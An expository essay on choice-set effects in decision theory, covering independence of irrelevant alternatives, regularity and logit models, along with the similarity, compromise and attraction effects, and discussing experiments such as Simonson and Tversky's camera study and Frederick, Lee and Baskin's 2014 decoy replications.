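# Choice-set effects and heterogeneous preferences: why the available alternatives change what people choose

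## Utility, choice sets and two rules of consistent choice

Adding an option that almost nobody chooses can change how people choose between the existing options. Suppose a kiosk sells a small soda for $3 and a large one for $5.10, and most customers buy the small. The owner then adds a medium soda for $5. Hardly anyone buys it, but some customers who would have bought the small now buy the large because it costs only ten cents more than the medium.

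When the other available options change someone's relative preference between two options, psychologists and economists call this a choice-set effect, or a context effect. Such effects matter to anyone who infers what people want from what they choose, including developers who train AI systems on human judgments. They are also easy to mistakenly infer from sales figures, which can shift in much the same way while every customer's preferences stay the same, because customers differ from one another or because different customers saw different price boards.

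Telling these cases apart requires a precise definition of consistent choice. Two rules, independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity, provide most of that definition. Both restrict how choice probabilities can change when an option is added or removed, so the probabilities must be defined first.

### From utility to choice probabilities

A person's *choice set* is the set of options available to her when she chooses. At the kiosk it was {small, large} and then became {small, medium, large}. Her *preference* between two options is which one she would rather have. *Utility* is a number assigned to each option, with a higher number for the option she prefers. The numbers only have to be consistent with her choices and need not measure pleasure or welfare.

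People offered the same set repeatedly don't always choose the same thing, as they would if they simply took the option with the highest utility. *Random Utility* (Strzalecki, 2025) starts from the fact that choices are random both in psychologists' experiments on perception and in economists' experiments on choice. The theory therefore works with *choice probabilities*, where P(i, S) is the probability that a person picks option i from choice set S. With enough repetitions, a researcher can estimate P(i, S) from how often the person picks i.

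A *random utility model* is one way to explain these probabilities. In it, each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total on that occasion. The random part can represent a passing mood, a lapse of attention, or anything else the researcher cannot observe.

The most common version is the *logit model*. Here the random parts are independent draws from one particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution. As Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, set out, an option with fixed utility u then has a probability proportional to exp(u). Call exp(u) the option's weight, w, and the formula becomes

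$$P(i, S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in the choice set. Suppose option A has a weight of 3 and option B a weight of 1. From {A, B}, the person picks A with a probability of 75 per cent and B with a probability of 25 per cent. Adding an option C with a weight of 4 raises the sum to 8, so A falls to 37.5 per cent, B falls to 12.5 per cent and C gets 50 per cent. A and B each lose half their probability, so A is still three times as likely as B.

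A different model that gives the same probabilities makes it easier to see why the ratio stays the same. In it, each option has an alarm clock with a constant chance of ringing in any given second, and the person takes the option whose clock rings first. A's clock is three times as likely as B's to ring in any given second. Adding a third clock means A and B are each chosen less often, but it doesn't affect when their clocks ring, so A is still chosen three times as often as B.

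Only the ratios of the weights affect the choice probabilities. Multiplying all three weights by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the weights whether the person likes everything in the set or just dislikes some options less than others.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) turns the constant ratio into a general rule. Take any two options i and j, and any two choice sets S and T that both contain them. Wherever the ratios have a value (0/0 has none), IIA requires

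$$\frac{P(i, S)}{P(j, S)} = \frac{P(i, T)}{P(j, T)}$$

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same rule in the late 1950s by treating choice as a process in stages. Under *Luce's choice axiom*, if T is a part of S that contains option i, then P(i, S) = P(i, T) × P(T, S), where P(T, S) is the probability that the pick from S lies in T. In the example, a pick from {A, B, C} lies in {A, B} half of the time, and A is picked from {A, B} 75 per cent of the time, so A is picked from {A, B, C} 37.5 per cent of the time. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that the staged rule and the constant ratio are equivalent. It also restates Luce's central theorem that, if every option has some chance against every other in a pair, the axiom holds exactly when there are weights that fit the logit formula. Under that condition, IIA implies the logit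 model without any assumption about Gumbel distributions.

IIA does not restrict data that consist only of pairs, because no pair of options also appears in a larger set where its odds could be compared. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* makes this point and notes that pairs must instead satisfy the Luce product rule, which requires odds to multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 1 to 4, then they must choose A over C at 3 to 4. Data that satisfy this rule do not show that the logit model also holds for sets of three or more. This matters for AI because developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit model for pairs, to learn from human comparisons.

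*Regularity*, a weaker rule, requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Formally, if T is a subset of S that contains option i, then P(i, T) ≥ P(i, S).

IIA in Luce's sense implies regularity because P(i, S) equals P(i, T) multiplied by a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Regularity does not imply IIA, as some invented numbers show. In each case, the person chooses A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time before C is added.

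| What C does when it joins {A, B} | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws on A and B in proportion | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 3 to 1 | holds | holds |
| Draws only on B | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6 to 1 | fails | holds |
| Draws on B and also sends some of B's share to A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5.3 to 1 | fails | fails |

We would expect the middle case if C were a near copy of B, as in the well-known example of the red bus and the blue bus. The last case has the same pattern as the soda kiosk, where A is the large soda and C is the medium.

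Every random utility model obeys regularity if its utilities do not depend on the choice set. On any one occasion, each option's random part has a definite value, so if A has the highest total utility among A, B and C, it also has the highest among A and B. A is therefore chosen from the smaller set on every occasion when it would be chosen from the larger one, and its probability of being chosen from the smaller set must be at least as high. The argument does not require the random parts to follow a Gumbel distribution or to be independent of each other.

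The condition that utilities stay fixed across choice sets is essential. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that a logit model whose utilities may differ from one choice set to the next can reproduce any system of choice probabilities, so it rules nothing out. When utilities are fixed, a failure of regularity is much more damaging than a failure of IIA. If IIA fails, the logit model is wrong, but another random utility model may fit. If one person's choices violate regularity, as in the bottom row of the table, no random utility model with fixed utilities fits them.

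### Other conditions with the same name

At least two other conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and arguments about choice-set effects sometimes slide between them.

One of these rules applies to choice without randomness. If a person picks x from a large set, she must also pick x from any smaller part of that set that contains it. In an old joke, a waitress offers the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Because he picks blueberry from the three pies, the rule requires him to pick it from the original two, but he had picked apple. The general form of the rule, which allows for ties, is a version of the weak axiom of revealed preference.

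How this relates to Luce's rule was long unclear. In 1973, Paramesh Ray argued that Luce's condition belonged in a different category altogether. Luce, in 1977, called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" and a natural probabilistic form of a principle due to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues largely side with Luce. They prove that a person obeys the choice axiom exactly when the options she has some chance of picking from each set satisfy the deterministic condition and her odds among those options stay constant from set to set. She chooses as if she first discarded all but the best options and then broke ties by logit weights. They also drop Luce's assumption that every option has some chance of being chosen, which they consider too restrictive because it can imply that people sometimes choose plainly worse options.

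*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies a person who narrows the set to a shortlist and then chooses from it using logit weights. It shows that if the shortlists are inconsistent with utility maximisation, regularity fails for some weights. For example, suppose A and B have weights 3 and 1, and both make the shortlist from {A, B}, but only A makes it from {A, B, C}. Adding C then raises A's probability from 75 to 100 per cent, violating regularity even though the weights have not changed.

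Arrow's other condition, from his impossibility theorem, requires a voting rule's collective ranking of two candidates to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The set of candidates can stay the same while voters' opinions of a third candidate change. Suppose five voters give 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and none to their last. Three rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B wins by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move C to the bottom, ranking the candidates B, A, C, then A wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed their mind about A against B. The voting rule has broken Arrow's condition, even though every voter may have been consistent. Arrow also proposed the deterministic condition on choices, in 1948 and 1959, which probably contributed to the confusion.

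From here on, IIA means the constant ratio of choice probabilities.

### One person or a whole population

A probability such as "75 per cent choose A" can describe one person who chooses A on three occasions out of four, or a group in which three people out of four always choose A. The mathematics of random utility is the same in both cases, since the random part can vary between occasions or between people. But a researcher would draw very different conclusions from a broken rule in each case.

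In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalls that before the 1960s, applied economists usually treated the market as a single representative agent. His approach began with differences in taste. If people weigh cost and convenience differently, some will drive and others will take the bus, and a change in the fare will lead those who were close to switching to do so. The probabilities in such a model are the shares of the population that choose each option, so the model doesn't require anyone to choose erratically.

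Tomlinson and colleagues separate individual-level IIA from group-level IIA. A person satisfies the individual rule if her utilities do not depend on the choice set. For the logit model to hold for a whole group, the utilities must also be the same for everyone. The middle row of the table shows a case where IIA holds for each individual but fails for the group. Suppose 75 per cent of people want only A, while the other 25 per cent have no use for A and like B and C equally. When the options are A and B, their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. When C is added, the second group splits evenly between B and C, and the shares become 75, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent. The ratio of A to B doubles, although no one's preference between them has changed. Mixture models, which treat a population as several groups with their own preferences, are designed for this kind of case.

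Regularity is more robust to averaging across people. If adding C raises nobody's probability of choosing A, it cannot raise the average probability either, as long as the same mix of people faces both choice sets. If people with different tastes see different sets, regularity can fail in the aggregate shares even when every individual's choices satisfy it.

Conversely, population shares can satisfy IIA even when individuals violate it. If adding the medium soda pushes some customers towards the large and just as many towards the small, total sales could match the logit model's predictions exactly.

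### Predicting choices from a new set

The rules are useful in practice because they let researchers use preferences inferred from one choice set to predict choices from another that no one has studied. For psychologists such as Luce, the rules also offered a standard of rationality for choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

Under IIA, someone who knows only that a person chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 37.5, 12.5 and 50 per cent can predict that, without C, the person will choose A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. Regularity alone implies only that A's share of choices from {A, B} is at least 37.5 per cent and B's at least 12.5 per cent, so A's share lies between 37.5 and 87.5 per cent. Such limits are still useful. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) considers rankings that a person builds by repeatedly picking a favourite from the remaining options, and uses regularity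 to set a lower bound on the probability of any ranking.

The best-known early test of this kind of forecast involved the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which was under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Planners wanted to know how many commuters would use it. McFadden explains in Access Magazine that the standard planning tool of the time tracked flows between zones of a city and was of little use for an entirely new mode of transport. His team surveyed individual travellers and modelled their choices using factors such as waiting time and the distance to a stop. In a logit model of this type, the forecaster calculates a new train's weight from its own time, cost and convenience, then adds that weight to the sum to work out the new shares.

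The official forecast had BART carrying about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2. McFadden admits that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. He does not blame IIA for the error about buses in this account. But IIA requires a new option to take the same fraction of every old option's share, and a new train could easily take a larger fraction from the buses than from the cars.

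## The similarity and compromise effects

A new train line tends to draw a larger share of bus riders than of car drivers because buses are more like trains. This is an example of the *similarity effect*, in which an added option takes a disproportionate share from the existing options that most resemble it. In the *compromise effect*, by contrast, an option gains on its rival when an added option puts it in the middle of the range, even if it resembles the added option more than its rival does.

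Hardly anyone buys the kiosk's medium soda, but in the similarity and compromise effects, a fair number of people choose the added option. This makes the data harder to interpret, because the shares alone don't show what those people would have chosen without it.

### Debreu's recordings and the two buses

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of the book that set out Luce's choice axiom. He imagined a record buyer who is indifferent between two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony by different conductors. When offered a recording of Debussy's quartet and either one of the Beethovens, the buyer chooses the Debussy 60 per cent of the time.

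These odds give the Debussy a weight of 3 and each Beethoven a weight of 2. When the shop stocks all three, the logit model gives the Debussy a probability of 3/7, or 43 per cent. A buyer who prefers the Debussy to either Beethoven would then buy a Beethoven more than half the time, just because the shop has two versions of the symphony. It seems more likely that the buyer would still choose the Debussy about 60 per cent of the time and split the other 40 per cent between the two conductors.

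In the version in most textbooks, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs on the same route at the same times. She doesn't care about the colour of a bus, so she would choose evenly between any two of the three options. The logit model therefore gives all three equal weights and predicts that she will choose each a third of the time. Adding a bus that differs only in colour would cut her driving from 50 to 33 per cent. With nine colours of bus, the model predicts that she would drive one day in ten. More plausibly, she would still drive 50 per cent of the time and take each of the two buses 25 per cent of the time.

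If that forecast is right, the ratio of car to red bus goes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. But regularity holds, because the car's probability stays at 50 per cent and the red bus's falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Fixed utilities can easily produce this pattern. For example, the commuter might prefer to drive on half of all mornings, and on the other half prefer to take a bus and get on whichever comes first.

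Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with three buses and a train. When the commuter chooses between one bus and the train, she picks the bus 60 per cent of the time. When all three buses are running, she takes each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. The train is then the most popular option, even though she picks it less often than any bus when the two are offered alone. They also point out that nobody can tell which options are duplicates by inspecting them. If a commuter cares about colour, a red bus and a blue bus are different options for her, however alike they are mechanically.

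Choices from pairs don't show which options are duplicates either, since the commuter would also split evenly between any two of three unrelated options she liked equally. Programs that infer a person's goals from choices among robot trajectories face a similar difficulty, since many trajectories are near-copies.

Debreu's record buyer was imaginary, but *Error Theory*, by Kohli and Jedidi, lists several experiments, most from the 1960s, in which real people broke a milder rule called order independence. Roughly, this rule says that adding an option can change the ratio of two other options' popularity, but not which of the two is more popular. Gul and colleagues describe such a reversal in their example of the buses and the train.

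### Three repairs to the logit model

The logit model fails here because it gives every option its own independent random part. If the commuter wants to finish a novel this morning, that favours the red and the blue bus equally. But the logit model draws the blue bus's random part separately, so adding the blue bus raises the chance that at least one bus is preferred to the car. The standard fixes all let similar options share some of their randomness.

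The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects* in 1972. In this model, a person picks one aspect that some of the options have, with probability proportional to its importance to her, and eliminates every option without it. She repeats this until only one option is left. Suppose privacy, which only the car offers, has an importance of 4, and being able to read, which both buses offer, has an importance of 3. One bus is red and the other is blue, and each color has an importance of 1.

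When the options are the car and the red bus, the car has 4 points of importance and the bus has 3 + 1, so she is equally likely to choose either. With all three options, the total is 9. She picks privacy 4 times in 9 and takes the car. She picks reading 3 times in 9, which eliminates the car, and then she is equally likely to choose either bus by its colour. In the remaining 2 cases in 9, she picks a colour straight away and takes the bus that has it. The car ends up with 44 per cent and each bus with 28 per cent. If colour had no importance and reading had 4 points, the car would get 50 per cent and each bus 25 per cent. If the buses had no aspect in common and each had 4 points of its own, each option would get a third, as in the logit model. Adding the blue bus therefore reduces the car's share less when the buses have more in common.

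*Nested logit* puts similar options into groups, called nests. The probabilities are the same as if the person first chose a nest and then an option within it, using the logit formula both times. The weight of a nest N is

$$W_N = \left(\sum_{j \in N} w_j^{1/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how different the options in the nest are from each other. With λ = 1, the weights simply add up and the model is the ordinary logit. As λ approaches 0, two identical options come to count as one. If the car and both buses have a weight of 1, the bus nest has a weight of 2 to the power λ. At λ = 0.5 this is 1.41, so the car gets 41 per cent and each bus 29 per cent.

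The ratio between the choice probabilities of two options in the same nest still can't change when other options come or go, and the researcher has to decide on the nests in advance. Sometimes no set of separate nests is right. Gul and colleagues describe a traveller who likes two destinations equally and doesn't care which airline she flies with. One large airline serves both destinations, and two smaller ones serve one each. When she can choose between the large airline and one of the small ones, she flies with the large one 75 per cent of the time, for all her trips to the destination that only it serves and half her trips to the other. When all three are available, she chooses the large one 50 per cent of the time, but the logit model would predict 60. The large airline overlaps with both small ones, which do not overlap with each other, so it belongs in two nests at once, which cross-nested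 logit models allow.

*Correlated probit* changes the random parts themselves. They follow a joint normal distribution, and the researcher can let them be correlated, so that on a morning when the red bus appeals more than usual, the blue bus probably does too. Suppose all three options have equal fixed utilities and equally variable random parts, the car's random part is independent of the others, and the two buses' random parts have a correlation of ρ. The car's probability is then

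$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right)$$

This gives one third when ρ is 0 and one half when ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.9 the result is still only 45 per cent, so buses that are very similar but not identical take a noticeable share from the car. Probit is more flexible than nested logit because any two options can be correlated. But ten options have 45 correlations to estimate or assume, and with more than a few options researchers usually have to approximate the probabilities by simulation.

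All three repairs keep each option's utility fixed from one choice set to the next, so none can violate regularity. The similarity effect therefore need not be a choice-set effect in the strict sense. For example, a town where half the people always drive and the other half take whichever bus comes first would produce the same 50, 25 and 25 percent shares.

### How an option gains by being in the middle

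Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2020) note in *Deviations of rational choice* that elimination by aspects explains the similarity effect but not the compromise effect. Later process models tried to explain both. Simonson (1989) tested the compromise effect, then a new prediction, in *Choice Based on Reasons*. He reasoned that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend. Someone who can't decide whether price or quality matters more can defend the middle option as a compromise between the two.

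His main study used 372 students on marketing courses at three American universities. Three versions of a questionnaire offered different choice sets for the same products. For calculators, he took five models along a line, each with more functions than the last but also more likely to need repair, and gave each group three neighbouring models. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, print the shares for each group:

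| Calculator | First group (124 students) | Second group (126) | Third group (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions, 1% chance of repair | 5% | not offered | not offered |
| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | not offered |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | not offered | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | not offered | not offered | 24% |

The 16-function and 24-function calculators were almost level when the 16-function one was in the middle. When the 24-function one was in the middle, it led by 45 per cent to 26. It fell behind the 32-function model when that one was in the middle. Across five kinds of product, Simonson reports that an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the compromise. Nine of the eleven comparisons were statistically significant, one of them only at the 10 per cent level.

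The evidence for his explanation is more mixed. Simonson told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. If people choose the middle because it is easy to defend, these students should have chosen it more often, but the effect was only 2.6 points larger for them, which could easily be chance. In a second study, students expected a middle choice to attract less criticism but did not expect it to be easier to justify. In a third, 21 students thought aloud while choosing. Those who chose the middle option usually talked longer, and most gave its position as a reason ("I'll take the middle alternative").

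Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the similarity and compromise effects, along with the attraction effect of a clearly inferior option, in a single perceptual task. They argue that this challenges the explanations consumer researchers had offered. For example, the idea that people choose a compromise because it is easy to defend seems unlikely to explain a perceptual judgment.

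### The camera experiment and extremeness aversion

Simonson and Tversky ran 22 experiments on students at three universities on the US West Coast. The best known used pictures, prices and descriptions of three Minolta 35mm cameras from a shopping catalogue. One group of 106 students chose between the basic X-370 at $169.99 and the Maxxum 3000i at $239.99, and split evenly. Another group of 115 could also choose the top model, the Maxxum 7000i at $469.99. In that group, 22 per cent chose the X-370, 57 per cent the 3000i and 21 per cent the 7000i.

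Among students who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the 3000i's share therefore rose from 50 to 72 per cent. Simonson and Tversky give a standard error of 6.8 points for this change, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. They found the same result among students who had looked through five cameras, including these three, before choosing. This makes it harder to argue that the larger choice set affected choices by showing students what was on the market, although buyers can sometimes learn something useful from the range on offer.

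Simonson and Tversky call this tendency *extremeness aversion*. An option is more attractive when it is intermediate in the choice set than when it is at one end. They derive this from loss aversion, the finding that people give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. To do so, they assume that people compare the available options with one another and treat each disadvantage like a loss.

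A made-up example shows how this favours the middle option. Suppose each of three cameras is one step better and one step more expensive than the last, and a buyer scores a camera by adding up its advantages over each alternative and subtracting twice its disadvantages. With only the basic and middle cameras available, each is one step ahead on one attribute and one step behind on the other, so both score 1 − 2 = −1 and they tie. When the top camera is added, the middle camera is one step from each of the others, so it scores −1 against both, for a total of −2. The basic and top cameras are two steps apart, so each scores 2 − 4 = −2 against the other and −1 against the middle one, for a total of −3. The buyer now prefers the middle camera to the basic one, although neither has changed.

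In some of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, adding a middle option took share mostly from one end of the range. When people chose between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a $149.99 Sony, 51 per cent picked the Emerson and 49 per cent the Sony. When a $64.99 Sony was added, 9 per cent picked the Emerson, 48 per cent the cheaper Sony and 43 per cent the expensive one. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization. They suggest that people dislike getting the lowest quality in a set more than they dislike paying the highest price, perhaps because quality is the purpose of the purchase and paying is only the means, but they admit they have no definite answer.

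### Whether stable tastes could explain the cameras

The two groups contained different people, and people want different things from a camera. We therefore need to check whether different but stable tastes among the students could explain the result, as they could with the car and the buses.

The three cameras lie on a line from cheap and basic to expensive and well equipped. Tastes along such a line are *single-peaked* if each person has an ideal point on it and likes a camera less the further it lies from that point in either direction. If a student likes the 7000i best of the three, her ideal point must lie above the 3000i, because otherwise she would prefer the 3000i to the more expensive 7000i. The 3000i and the X-370 both lie below her ideal point, and the 3000i is closer, so she prefers it to the X-370 and would have bought it if the 7000i had not been available.

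The same is true of every student who chose the 7000i. The new camera can take buyers only from the middle one, so the X-370 should keep its half of the students. Given the 7000i's 21 per cent share, the table compares the other two cameras' forecast shares with their actual shares.

| | X-370 | 3000i | 7000i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, observed | 50% | 50% | not offered |
| Three cameras, if tastes are stable and single-peaked | 50% | 29% | 21% |
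| Three cameras, if the logit model holds | 39.5% | 39.5% | 21% |
| Three cameras, observed | 22% | 57% | 21% |

The X-370's share fell to less than half of what was predicted. The 28-point gap is more than four times its standard error and is in the opposite direction to the similarity effect, which would have lowered the 3000i's share.

Other products fail the same test. In the cassette player experiment, 45 per cent chose the Emerson when the middle Sony was the only alternative. Its share should have stayed the same when the expensive Sony was added, but it fell to 9 per cent. For the calculators, we can use the first group's choices to predict the second group's. Without the 8-function model, its 5 per cent would move to the 16-function model, giving it 53 per cent. The 32-function model could then take buyers only from the 24-function one, so the 16-function model should still have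 had 53 per cent, but it had 26 per cent.

The argument holds only if tastes are single-peaked, and they might not be. The catalogue describes the X-370 as having aperture priority and manual metering, and stresses the 3000i's automatic features. A keen photographer might want the 7000i most and the X-370 next, because she would rather control a simple camera herself than pay for a moderately clever one. If every student who chose the 7000i was like this, all 21 points would come from the X-370, and the shares would be 29, 50 and 21 per cent. The observed 22, 57 and 21 differ from these by only 7 points, or about one standard error. So without some restriction on tastes, the camera shares don't rule out stable differences between people as the explanation. But for those differences to explain the whole result, practically everyone who chose the 7000i would have to rank the 3000i last, which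 is hard to believe.

Simonson's experiment with calculator batteries avoids this problem because nobody could choose the added option. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 per cent chance. When the questionnaire listed only these two, 57 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. When it also listed a 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, but marked it as unavailable, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours and had a 6 per cent risk, 40 per cent did. All three groups had the same two options, so if the groups were alike and their tastes were stable, the same share of each should have chosen the 12-hour battery, whatever those tastes were. The questionnaire also told everyone the range of each attribute across the market, so they had less to learn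 from the unavailable battery.

The other premise is that the groups were alike. Assigning students to choice sets at random would make them so, apart from chance differences. If the students who saw three cameras were richer or keener on photography, fewer of them would have wanted the X-370 in the first place. In describing their method, Simonson and Tversky say they compared different groups of students who filled in questionnaires in classrooms, but they do not mention random assignment. Simonson says he randomly assigned students to the conditions about justifying their choices, but he does not say how he distributed the three versions of the choice sets. Mixing the versions within each classroom would have been nearly as good as random assignment, but giving each class a single version would not, because classes in different subjects may differ. For group differences to explain the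 camera result, only about 22 per cent of the second group could have preferred the X-370 to the 3000i, compared with half of the first. Badly matched groups could differ that much, but poor matching is a much less plausible explanation for the middle option gaining every time across a whole series of products.

When the same people choose from different sets, differences between groups can't explain the results. Sharpe, Staelin and Huber used this design in three studies of soft drinks. They report that extremeness aversion, together with insensitivity to price, leads people to buy larger drinks when a seller drops the smallest size or adds a bigger one. Some of this increase would occur even if tastes were stable, because people who wanted the smallest drink have to choose something else and some people will want the new large one. But stable tastes would not lead someone to switch from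 a small drink to a medium because a large is now available. Finding people who do this requires the kind of data Sharpe and colleagues used to estimate each person's demand as a function of prices and the sizes on offer.

### Effects on IIA and regularity

Both effects break IIA, but they favour different options.

| | Similarity effect | Compromise effect |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A blue bus joins a car and a red bus | The 7000i joins the X-370 and the 3000i |
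| Option that gains on its rival | The one less like the newcomer | The one next to the newcomer |
| Ratio of that option to its rival | Car to red bus: from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 | 3000i to X-370: from 1 to 1 to 2.6 to 1 |
| IIA | Fails | Fails |
| Regularity | Holds | Can hold or fail |
| Can fixed utilities explain it? | Yes | Only with implausible tastes, and not at all if regularity fails |

When the 7000i was added to the cameras, the 3000i's share rose from 50 to 57 per cent. A real increase would violate regularity, but this one is only about one standard error. Simonson and Tversky accept that extremeness aversion need not violate regularity, so a researcher who tested only for regularity could miss the compromise effect completely. They rely instead on the *betweenness inequality*, which says that when a new extreme option is added, the middle option should lose at least as large a fraction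 of its share as the option at the opposite extreme. They argue that this follows from stable utilities under very plausible conditions. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) likewise describes extremeness aversion as contrary to both IIA and the betweenness inequality.

Some of the polarization experiments produced violations of regularity. When students chose between dental insurance plans covering 50 and 90 per cent of costs, 43 per cent took the 90 per cent plan. When a plan covering 67 per cent was also available at $195 a year, 55 per cent took the 90 per cent plan. With fewer than 60 students in each group, that difference could be due to chance, although Simonson and Tversky report violations in five of seven such tests. The $195 plan was also rather poor value compared with the other two, so the attraction effect may have contributed.

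*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) finds no logical connection between IIA and regularity, but it uses IIA to mean a weaker condition than the constant ratio.

A flexible enough random utility model can hide the difference between the two effects. A correlated probit could come close to the camera shares if the random parts of utility for the X-370 and the 7000i were almost perfectly correlated, because the new camera would then take nearly all its buyers from the X-370. The model would be treating the cheapest and the most expensive camera as near-duplicates, like the red and the blue bus. It would fit the data well, but it would represent an aversion to extremes as a correlation between the two cameras, and it could predict choices badly for a set with a different middle option.

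The two effects can also cancel out. The 7000i resembles the 3000i more than it resembles the X-370, so similarity should hurt the 3000i, while being the new middle option should help it. The shares show only the net result. Simonson expected this and placed some of his added options away from the existing pair to keep the similarity effect small. If the two effects were equally strong, the old options would lose share in proportion to their original shares, and the data would fit the logit model.

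## The attraction effect of a dominated option

In the camera experiment, 21 per cent of the students chose the added camera, so stable tastes might partly explain the shares. Stable tastes can explain much less when almost nobody chooses the added option. One way to create such an option is to add a worse copy of an existing one.

Adding a worse copy of an option can make the original more popular. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*, or the decoy effect. The original is the *target*, its rival is the *competitor*, and the worse copy is the *decoy*.

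### Asymmetric dominance

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose someone is choosing between flats that all cost the same, and she cares only about floor space and the walk to work.

| Flat | Floor space | Walk to work | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | 10 minutes | | Smaller but closer |
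| B | 60 m² | 30 minutes | Larger but further away | |
| C | 35 m² | 15 minutes | Worse on both | Smaller but closer |
| D | 55 m² | 35 minutes | Larger but further away | Worse on both |
| E | 35 m² | 35 minutes | Worse on both | Worse on both |

Neither A nor B dominates the other. A dominates C, but B does not, because C is closer to work than B. This makes C *asymmetrically dominated* and a decoy for A. D is a decoy for B in the same way. Both A and B dominate E, so E favours neither.

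A decoy can be worse than its target in different ways. A's strong point is its short walk and its weak point is its size. A *range decoy* is worse only on the weak point, such as a 35 m² flat that is also 10 minutes away, and it widens the range of sizes on offer. A *frequency decoy* is worse only on the strong point, such as a 40 m² flat that is 15 minutes away.

The kiosk's medium soda costs ten cents less than the large, so it is not strictly dominated. But hardly anyone would give up the extra soda to save ten cents, and researchers often use nearly dominated options like this as decoys.

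### The 1982 experiment and why it breaks regularity

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about nine percentage points on average.

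The similarity effect suggests the opposite. The decoy resembles the target more than it does the competitor, so it should take its few buyers mainly from the target, as the blue bus takes riders from the red one.

The result also violates regularity. Suppose a share p of people choose the target when only two options are available, and a share d choose the decoy when it is added. Under regularity, adding the decoy can't raise the target's share above p or the competitor's share above 1 − p, so the target's new share must lie between p − d and p.

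If 2 per cent choose the decoy, this range is two points wide, compared with 21 points for the cameras. The range is the same for any mixture of stable tastes, as long as the groups shown the two choice sets are alike. If the target's share rises above p by more than chance would explain, some people's preferences must have depended on the choice set.

A rise in the target's share relative to the competitor's is weaker evidence, because it breaks IIA but can be consistent with regularity.

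The effect soon became one of the best known in consumer research. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists reports of it in children, monkeys, cats, hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and slime moulds. But Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) already described the test results as mixed, although they concluded that the effect was real and not just a product of the laboratory.

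### The replication dispute of 2014

Most demonstrations described each option with two numbers, for example a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. Shoppers rarely see products described like this. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies testing whether the effect still occurs when people can see, taste or touch the options.

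Their most informative comparisons kept the options the same and changed only how one attribute was shown. In the first study, 507 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of winning $197 and a 28 per cent chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of winning $507. Some people saw the chances as numbers, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. A second study of 791 people used smaller prizes. In a third, 240 people chose between televisions whose picture quality was shown as either a rating or a photograph.

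| Choice | How one attribute appeared | Target's share without the decoy | Target's share with the decoy | Decoy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for large prizes | Number | 14% | 28% | 2% |
| Gambles for large prizes | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% | 0% |
| Gambles for small prizes | Number | 21% | 37% | 0% |
| Gambles for small prizes | Shaded wheel | 34% | 35% | 0% |
| Televisions | Number | 33% | 57% | 2% |
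| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% | 2% |

When the effect's best-known critics presented the options with numbers, the target's share rose by 14 to 24 points, far more than regularity allows. With wheels, the effect disappeared. With photographs, the target lost share, but the loss fell just short of statistical significance and did not recur when they repeated the study on the web.

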